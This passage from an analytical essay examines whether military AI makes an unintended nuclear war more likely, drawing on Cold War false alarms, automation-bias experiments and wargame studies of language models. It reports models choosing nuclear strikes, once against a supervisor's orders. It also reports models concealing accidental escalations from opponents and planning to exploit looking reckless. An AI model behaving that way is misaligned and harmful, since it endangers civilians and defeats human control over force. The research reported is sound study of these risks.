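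Opinions differ widely on how dangerous this was. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects accounts from both countries. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, and President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate, since the war in Chechnya had made Russia's army look weak. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10.

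### What the near misses can support

The three cases show warning systems failing for different reasons (a software test, a trick of the light and a lost message) and people catching the errors. Podvig reports that in 1979 and 1980 sensor readings led American command centres to hold roughly 1,500 to 2,000 first-level conference calls a year, and that officers judged fewer than 100 of those events a year to be a possible threat to North America. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, lists five second-level calls, which involve senior officers, between October 1979 and June 1980. There had never been a third-level call, which brings in the president.

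That is a good record, but we can't infer from it how often luck was needed. If each serious alarm had an even chance of leading to war, independently of the others, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of getting through three without a war. Ruling out a 1% or greater chance of war per alarm with 95% confidence would take about 300 serious alarms without a war, and the public record contains far fewer.

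Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the American false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis in relations. False warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and passed without disaster, which is some evidence against the view that a false alarm during a crisis would lead to one. But none of the three alarms came while the two powers were fighting each other, which is when military AI would have the most opportunity to do harm.

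### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general reason to expect such failures. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily follow. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other so quickly that operators have no time to stop and think. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sometimes turn small faults into a large accident, however careful its staff are. Extra safeguards can make this worse, since each is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

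The false alarm of June 1980 is an example. NORAD constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, so that they could tell the line was working. A chip that cost less than half a dollar apparently began writing 2s into the message. Strategic Air Command's screens showed 2 missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD told the other centres that its sensors had detected nothing, but the alarm still took 33 minutes to end. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers returned and the crews started their engines again. As Podvig points out, a feature meant to check the circuits had introduced a new point of failure.

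Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley took a more hopeful view, based on aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do hazardous work for years with few disasters. They credited backup equipment, constant training, learning from small errors and leaders who put safety first. Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's. According to Sagan, officials blamed cheap chips or individual mistakes and avoided asking what was wrong with their organisations.

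The warning systems provide evidence for both views. After the false attack in 1979, NORAD spent $16 million on a separate test site, and after 1980 it changed the message that had caused the trouble. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite in a different orbit, so that sunlight could not cause false readings from both orbits at once. But GAO had warned about NORAD's computers before the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the false attack. A 1985 GAO review found that false events were still occurring. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that failures had continued after 1980 but had not triggered alerts. The organisations seem to have become better at containing false alarms than at preventing them.

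Containing an error depends on having time to check it, and policy can remove that time. In the late 1970s the United States added to its war plan an option to launch missiles before incoming warheads landed. William Odom, then on the White House national security staff, argued in 1979 against a rapid launch on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough", according to a document from the National Security Archive. Operators also need a system to stay the same long enough for them to learn how it fails. Forden and colleagues note that by 2000 Russia had more than fifteen years' experience with its warning satellites. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may fail in ways its users have never seen.

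### The argument in four premises

The case that AI could help to cause a catastrophic war can be set out as follows:

1. AI enters the chain that runs from sensors to the decision to use force.
2. In a crisis, some of these systems make serious errors or lean towards force.
3. People do not catch the error or the bad advice in time.
4. The other side answers, and the clash grows to a catastrophic scale.

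All four have to hold in the same crisis. The claim that AI makes such a war more likely also requires comparing the errors made with AI to those made without it, because people already misread radar screens. A program that checked the 1983 signals against the weather and the position of the sun might have rejected them at once. AI increases the danger only if it adds more errors than it removes, or if the errors it adds are harder to catch.

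The near misses give some reason to fear that AI could make errors harder to catch. In 1979 and 1980, officers could check an alarming display against data directly from satellites and radars. They may lose that independent check if software merges all the data into one assessment. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the faulty June 1980 display had been an assessment by a sophisticated AI program. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD did not know how the program had reached its answer.

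### AI in the chain of decision

The first premise is the easiest to support. The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy aims to connect sensors and commanders across the American armed forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe its three stages as sense, make sense and act. AI is central to the second stage, organising and analysing incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The strategy also includes plans to integrate nuclear command and control. It is unclear to outsiders how far this has gone, and in 2025 congressional auditors were still recommending a framework to measure the programme's progress.

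The public evidence about China is less specific. Sisson writes that both countries' armed forces are actively developing platforms that incorporate AI models. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, goes further, describing the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI tools into both conventional and nuclear command systems. But Daryl Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, campaigns for restraint, and he names no Chinese system. The premise is therefore well supported for conventional forces but still partly an inference for Chinese nuclear command.

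Chinese scholars share this worry. Sun Chenghao, in the reply to Sisson, warns of an "intelligentized arms race" and suggests joint exercises on unintentional escalation along land borders and in contested waters. Sun thinks machine failures alone seldom start a crisis, and that misreading the other side's intentions usually plays a part. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has called for military restraint to prevent catastrophic damage from AI weapons, according to Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. A commentary in China-US Focus urges the two countries to prevent "technological and operational loss of control".

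Some Americans who expect the rivalry to stay fierce agree. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls military AI the most tractable subject for talks because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. This shared view makes it harder to dismiss the worry as one side's propaganda. It is weaker evidence of what the Chinese military will do, since scholars who join such dialogues probably already favour restraint.

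The second and third premises depend on other evidence, mainly simulated crises in which language models act as advisers, and research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Even before AI, officials had little time to respond to a warning of attack. On 3 October 1979 the Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning to report a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

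### From a clash to a catastrophe

The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. *Wars are not accidents* (Lin-Greenberg, 2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. In 1962 the United States did not retaliate when Soviet troops in Cuba shot down an American spy plane. In January 2024 a drone attack by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and that April Iran launched a large drone and missile attack on Israel, but neither immediately led to full-scale war.

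These cases are a strong reason to doubt that one stray drone, or even one sunken ship, would cause a nuclear war. But in each case leaders had time to think and a fairly accurate idea of what had happened. The argument is stronger once fighting has begun. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, observes that escalation easily reinforces itself whatever set it off, because not losing becomes a goal in its own right. In 2008, RAND found that American and Chinese doctrine both stressed surprise, speed and deep strikes, and that neither seemed to consider how an opponent would react in a limited war. Doctrine may have changed since then, but strikes of that kind are what Posen feared could put nuclear forces at risk.

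AI could make escalation at this stage more or less likely. RAND's researchers warned that any technology that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality also lets it cross thresholds faster. But if software quickly established that a strike had resulted from a malfunction, the other government would have a reason to hold back, provided it believed the explanation.

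## Whether AI advisers lean towards escalation

The argument that AI makes an unintended war more likely depends partly on the premise that AI systems make mistakes or lean towards force in a crisis. Researchers have tested whether language models lean towards force by having them play roles in simulated crises, or wargames, and recording their choices. Many models choose force, and some choose nuclear weapons, but their choices depend heavily on how the researchers word the task and score the game.

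### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an experiment that several later teams built on. They invented eight countries, some content with the world order and some eager to change it, and had a single language model play all eight for 14 simulated days. Each day the model wrote private reasoning for each country, then chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A second model described the consequences, and the next day began from that description. The researchers tested five models, starting each from a quiet world, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack in separate runs. They told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention that this was a simulation.

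All five models escalated, even from the quiet opening. They tended to build up arms against each other, their jumps in violence were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions still outnumbered escalatory ones, as Fujimoto and Benz point out. GPT-4-Base was the most violent and erratic model and the only one not trained on human feedback, according to the researchers' policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). Commercial chatbots normally have that training, so the most alarming results came from the model least like one an armed force would buy.

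The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done any better. *Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 paper by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, made that comparison. In its study, 107 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds formed 21 teams playing advisers to an American president. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces a mass of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for opening fire, including how far to rely on a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams planned a response. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated teams that faced the same choices.

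The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. In the first move, GPT-3.5 was more likely than the experts to let the weapon fire automatically, and GPT-4 was more likely to let it pick targets for a person to fire at. Both also favoured holding fire unless fired upon. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models were more likely to escalate in the first move and showed no clear pattern in the second.

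The overall count of aggressive minus de-escalatory actions complicates that conclusion. Models that had to decide immediately scored lower than the experts, and their scores rose towards the human level when they first wrote out an imaginary discussion among the advisers. These discussions were poor, as the advisers hardly ever disagreed and their choices stayed much the same whether the researchers described them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

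Later work makes it hard to attribute these results to primitive models. According to Fujimoto and Benz, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and found that stronger reasoning did not prevent it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applied the method to more realistic conflicts and added measures of legal and moral risk. The methods changed most in 2026, when researchers ran longer games in which models could bluff, and asked the same question repeatedly to see whether the answer changed.

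### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Most of the headlines are based on an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

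In each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts the opponent's next move. It then announces what it intends to do (its signal) and separately chooses what it will do (its action), which may differ from the signal. Both sides choose at the same moment from a list of 30 options. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one sends all forces back to where they started. The other 21 escalate from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The program shows the models a description of each option in words but hides the number assigned to it, which ranges from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

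The game also has accidents. When a side takes any nuclear action, even a warning, there is a 5% to 15% chance that the program raises it by one to three steps. Only that side learns that the change was accidental.

Claude crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. At least one side crossed it in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through the accident rule, after choosing a final warning in one game and a wider campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing said that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Given the same briefing, Claude noted that the intelligence might be wrong and opened by sending its forces back to their starting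 positions.

The figures for tactical use may overstate how often a model fired a nuclear weapon, because they count every choice at or above the first nuclear strike on the hidden scale, and two of the options above that point are threats against cities. They also describe whole games, which averaged about 16 turns, or some 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice had a 5% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, about 80% of games would still contain one. Payne lists 28 choices above the threshold that had a later turn in which the opponent could respond, out of roughly 650 choices in all. Even if both sides had also crossed the threshold on the last turn of every game, the share would be about 11%. That is still very high for nuclear weapons, but it means the models usually chose an option below the threshold.

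No model chose any of the eight concessions in any turn. The mildest action any of them took was returning to starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the rules probably explain much of it. After each turn, the side with the higher action generally gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins outright. A side that concedes therefore loses ground unless its opponent concedes more, and the rules for victory don't take deaths into account. A model that gave up a disputed island to avoid a nuclear exchange would be losing the game, even though a real leader who did the same might save millions of people.

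The accidents are more relevant to the danger of a war that nobody intended. They happened in 18 of the 21 games, 46 in all. The program prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did, and the opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Some models planned to benefit from looking reckless. An incident channel between governments is meant to encourage each side to tell the other about accidents. Here too, the rules may have made silence the better move, because an opponent had no way to check an explanation.

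### The same question five times

Models look much more cautious in a test made of short questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, 76 about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied some sentences and the real country making the decision, which produced 9,514 versions. Eight models answered each version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In a crisis scenario, the model recommends one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

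The share of crisis answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its crisis answers, and Claude never did. The models are hard to rank from dovish to hawkish because Gemini chose not to escalate most often, in 58% of answers, but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9%.

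Jensen and colleagues see this near-absence of nuclear use as consistent with the taboo that has held among governments since 1945, whereas Payne found that the taboo did not stop the models. The results differ partly because a long game offers many more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question does. The models in the tournament had also often spent several turns in a worsening fight and had a score to defend.

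For anyone thinking of using such a system, the benchmark's most useful result is that the models often changed their answers between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis versions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The benchmark shuffled the options each time, but a separate check found that their order had little effect. DeepSeek was the least consistent model, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from questions on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. An officer whom it advised to make a nuclear threat could often have received milder advice by asking again. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models, which shows that a consistent model is not necessarily a safe one.

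The models' choices depended more on which country they advised than on how the prompt was worded. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States, with China just below Britain. Some of these differences may reflect good advice, because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear options by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant rise.

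These country effects may not be stable either. In an earlier study, Jensen's group asked seven older models about escalation more generally and found them most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

### How the task changes the choice

In one of the tournament's scenarios, two powers compete for the last accessible deposits of vital minerals, and whoever holds more territory after turn 15 gets everything. GPT-5.2 reached turn 15 slightly behind Claude. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but described the alternative as "certain strategic defeat", and it chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

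An example with invented numbers shows how much of that choice could come from the rules. Suppose a strike has a 60% chance of winning the minerals, a 10% chance of starting an all-out war and a 30% chance of achieving nothing. Winning is worth 1 point, losing is worth 0, and an all-out war subtracts L points, so the expected score of a strike is 0.6 − 0.1 × L. Waiting gives a 40% chance of catching up by ordinary means if there are turns left, and no chance on the last turn.

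| Cost of all-out war (L) | Strike | Wait, with turns left | Wait, on the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the penalty for war, L, is zero, striking is always better. At a penalty of 3, waiting is better until the last turn, when striking becomes better. At a penalty of 10, waiting is better even on the last turn. An instruction to win no matter what sets L near zero, and an instruction to avoid nuclear war sets it high. The scoring rule, the deadline and the instruction can each reverse the recommendation without changing the estimate of what a strike would do. Language models don't necessarily calculate expected scores, but in experiments their choices have shifted in directions consistent with this arithmetic.

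Deadlines had a large apparent effect in the tournament. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. However, the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening briefings, such as a plot to overthrow the government, so Payne cannot fully separate the two causes. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) offers a cleaner test with a different game and four models. War broke out in 65% of the ordinary games and in all 80 games in which the players knew play would end after exactly ten periods. It broke out in 42.5% of the games in which the players could communicate.

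Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the problem to one decision. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a game, after nine rounds of fixed history. The prompt says that its leaders expect it to "WIN" and that the enemy cannot retaliate, and it doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Nine models made the decision 30 times in each version. These are the launch rates for five of them, with the prompt in English:

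| Model | Losing without a launch | Level | Winning anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when it was going to win without launching. But it recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its crisis answers in the benchmark, and it never deliberately chose all-out war in the tournament. It launched most readily when the rules removed every downside of launching, so this evidence does not support calling it warlike or peaceful in general.

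Instructions that have nothing to do with strategy can matter as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the games it was already winning. When Touchent added a sentence telling it to write its analysis in English, as it presumably did already, the rate rose to 93%. When the sentence asked for Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%. In Japanese, the model wrote more about victims and moral cost. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of the language.

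Wording can also make a model less likely to use force. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the 2024 wargame from its quiet opening with Mistral 7B, a small model they chose as a hard test because it has had relatively little safety training. Lowering the setting that controls the randomness of the model's output from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to write about de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only about 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature.

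The improvement is large, but it comes from one model and ten runs per condition, and escalation scores still rose over the 14 days. The study also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, and a model can score low on escalation by conceding everything. If an instruction of fewer than fifty words can calm a model, another of similar length can presumably make it more aggressive. Even a well-meant instruction can have this effect. In the Taiwan Strait wargame, GPT-3.5 became more likely to recommend firing on the Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

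### What simulated crises can show

Panda and Reddie (2026), two nuclear specialists with wargaming experience, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that these experiments should not be called wargames, because a wargame exists to study human judgment under pressure, and models playing each other produce data about models. This is a good reason not to treat the tournament as a forecast of how Washington and Beijing would behave. The objection is weaker when the question is what an AI adviser would recommend, because answering that requires data about models.

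Panda and Reddie also suggest why models might lean towards force. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would learn the exaggeration. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the AI companies can check it against the training data. It also doesn't easily explain why models differ, since many of them presumably learned from much of the same literature.

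A larger problem is that playing a leader differs from advising one. Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer who gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks for several ways to deter an attack, with reasons. A lean towards force might then appear in which options the model leaves out or how likely it makes an attack sound. None of these experiments measures either. The benchmark comes closest because its models recommend an action to a government, but they must choose one from a list.

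Fixed lists of options distort the models' answers, though not always towards force. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all subjects, the alternatives they proposed were mostly combinations or conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Where the proposal clearly differed from the model's usual answer, it was milder in eight cases and more forceful in four. Real advisers can also ask for more information or suggest a private message to the other side, which the list did not allow.

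The stakes in these games are invented, and models may respond differently because of that. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Models sounded more sober about a real conflict in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), where they followed the Iran war as it unfolded and tended to rate a nuclear detonation as highly unlikely and nuclear threats as plausible. But they were predicting what others would do, and it is easier to be sober about that than about one's own decision. Invented stakes also can't fully explain the escalation, because the models in the 2024 wargame escalated after being told that the consequences were real.

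It is also unclear how much escalation is too much. The benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers for comparison, and the tournament had no human players. Human experts in the same position might have threatened nuclear force in 5% of cases or in 30%. Too much restraint can also be a mistake. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without deadlines against other models, partly because its opponents learned that they could pressure it with little risk. A government that followed such an adviser might encourage the attack it was trying to avoid.

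The evidence therefore gives limited support to the premise that AI advisers lean towards escalation. Some models recommend force, and occasionally nuclear force, where a more careful adviser would not. A launch by a country that has already won is a clear example. The evidence that models are erratic is stronger than the evidence that they are aggressive, because it does not depend on knowing the right answer. An erratic adviser can be dangerous in a crisis if the officer using it has time to ask only once. No one reviewed the model's choice in any of these experiments, so they do not show whether an officer would have accepted it.

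The three models in the tournament already have successors, and results for one version may be a poor guide to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are from the same company and generation, yet with the two sides level, one never launched and the other launched 93% of the time. To know how its adviser behaves, an armed force would have to test that exact system, with its own instructions and documents, and retest it after every update.

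## Whether people would stop a machine's error before it became a war

An officer who gets bad advice from a program can still reject it. The argument that AI makes an unintended war more likely depends on two assumptions. The first is that people will often fail to reject bad advice, because they trust the program too much or have no time to check it. The second is that the resulting clash will grow into a catastrophe. Experiments provide some evidence about trust. The evidence about time pressure and escalation is thinner, and comes mainly from an analogy with the stock market, a wargame, one lopsided war and the record of earlier crises.

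### Too much trust and too little

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after people answered, and they could then keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether to describe the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether to call it extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

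The main measure was how often people switched. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners tend to distrust AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and the best informed strike a better balance. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are only a few percentage points, and switching was often right. The sample also contained hardly any experts, as only 25 people correctly answered both questions in a short quiz about AI.

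In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To count mistakes and not just switches, they looked only at the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer.

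| Outcome | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted figures account for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. When the advice was wrong, the cadets gave up a correct answer less than half as often as the public, but they still did so about one time in twelve, with the evidence in front of them.

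Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, but the 45% figure is probably much too high. The 702 members of the public each played five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in about four of every nine, or roughly 1,560 rounds in total. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, so it seems to include those in which the correct advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who kept that answer agreed with the AI but would be counted as rejecting its advice.

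Cadets taking a survey are an imperfect stand-in for officers in combat. They were not tired or frightened, no superior was waiting for an answer, and nobody would die if they got it wrong. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, which earned them a small bonus in course marks. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, whereas the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the cadets' better judgment, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Knowing more about AI made no measurable difference in their adjusted comparison, so the kind of person West Point admits could also explain the result.

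The experiment also left out a common form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. It gave people no time to get used to a reliable system, either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies, so an officer whose software has been right every day for six months may be less alert than any of the cadets.

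People can also cause deaths by distrusting a machine that is right. On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian boats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 only seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives a slightly more complicated account. Aegis recorded an aircraft that was climbing along a civilian route and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported a fighter descending towards them. The crew had the correct data but, under great stress, saw what they expected to see.

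In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* attributes this to false confidence in the system's identification of friend and foe. A human check removes some errors and adds others. Suppose a program is wrong in 5% of cases, and its operator catches 80% of those errors but overrules 3% of its correct answers. The combined error rate is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 3.9%, only slightly better than the program's 5%.

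Commanders can also decide in advance how much error to accept. Early reports about Lavender, a program that Israel's army used to find suspected militants in Gaza, said operators had only seconds to approve a target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, more careful operators would not have changed much.

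### Flash wars and the flash crash

Even a well-trained officer needs time to check a machine's advice. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has warned of a "flash war", most recently in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not, so each side gives its machines more authority to respond. Once fighting starts, each side's machines react to the other's within seconds. Nobody has tested how the two sides' software interacts, because each side keeps its own secret. A small exchange could therefore grow into a large one before any leader knows that fighting has begun.

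The name comes from the "flash crash" in American markets on 6 May 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) gives the findings of an investigation by staff of the two federal market regulators. At 2.32 that afternoon, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the level of the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by the volume of trading in the previous minute and ignored the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within milliseconds, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them on, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Other buyers withdrew, and the price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

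At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, while the fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2.51.

None of these programs had to malfunction for the market to crash. This is the most important lesson for war, because testing each side's weapons separately would not reveal the problem. Defense One (2015) instead compared the crash with Petrov's false alarm in 1983 and argued that people can serve as a "human circuit breaker". But an automatic rule stopped the E-Mini's fall before anyone had worked out what was happening.

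The analogy understates the danger in some respects. An exchange can halt everybody at once, so no trader loses by stopping. Battlefields have no such safeguard, as Scharre noted in an article that CNAS (2018) posted. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has proposed circuit breakers for military AI, and either side could build them into its own weapons. A swarm of drones, for example, could stop attacking after a set number of losses until a person approved further attacks. But a side that pauses alone gives its enemy an opening. Nor can anyone undo a missile strike the way the exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades.

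In other respects the danger is smaller than the analogy suggests. Trading programs all respond to the same price and can reverse a purchase almost instantly at little cost. Ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to get into position, and they run out of ammunition. Most of the automated weapons that navies have used for decades only shoot down incoming missiles, and two such systems can't start a war with each other unless one side fires a missile. A flash war on land or at sea would require both sides to let large numbers of offensive weapons choose targets and fire without approval. The analogy fits cyber and electronic warfare better, because software carries out both attack and defence and a person's approval would come too late.

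### A wargame with thinking machines

RAND researchers led by Yuna Wong used a wargame with human players to examine the problem in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future where the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance a China that dominates East Asia, and every side has AI and autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves in December 2020.

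In the game, Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, and set their ships' missile defences to work fully autonomously. China watched at first, then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China used submarines and drones to stop Japanese shipping, and it sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot these down. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China answered with a full missile attack on their fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. When the game ended, the American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

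RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in a wargame. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says that machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage", and that the first deaths changed the course of the game. RAND also compared different mixes of people and machines, and judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can hold back and losing a drone is easier to accept. It judged the risk highest when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. Japan and the United States mostly had the safer arrangement, but this left China to set the pace.

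The moves in the game only partly support the conclusion about speed. The killing began when Japan and the United States sank the submarine, and people made most of the decisions on their side. The sinking followed a long series of provocations whose meaning they had failed to understand, not a few seconds of machine combat. The game is better evidence that AI advice can make a country's behaviour hard to interpret. Because it was a single game in which people had to imagine how future machines would behave, it shows how such a war could develop but not how likely it is.

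Players also switched systems to more automatic settings to show resolve. This signal resembles Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance, but it works only if the opponent notices, and a software setting is hard to see from outside. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, particularly signals of de-escalation. Burgess Laird, one of the researchers, gives an example in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A government might slow its attacks to make room for talks while its opponent's weapons, programmed to exploit every opening, kept advancing.

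### The war on Iran

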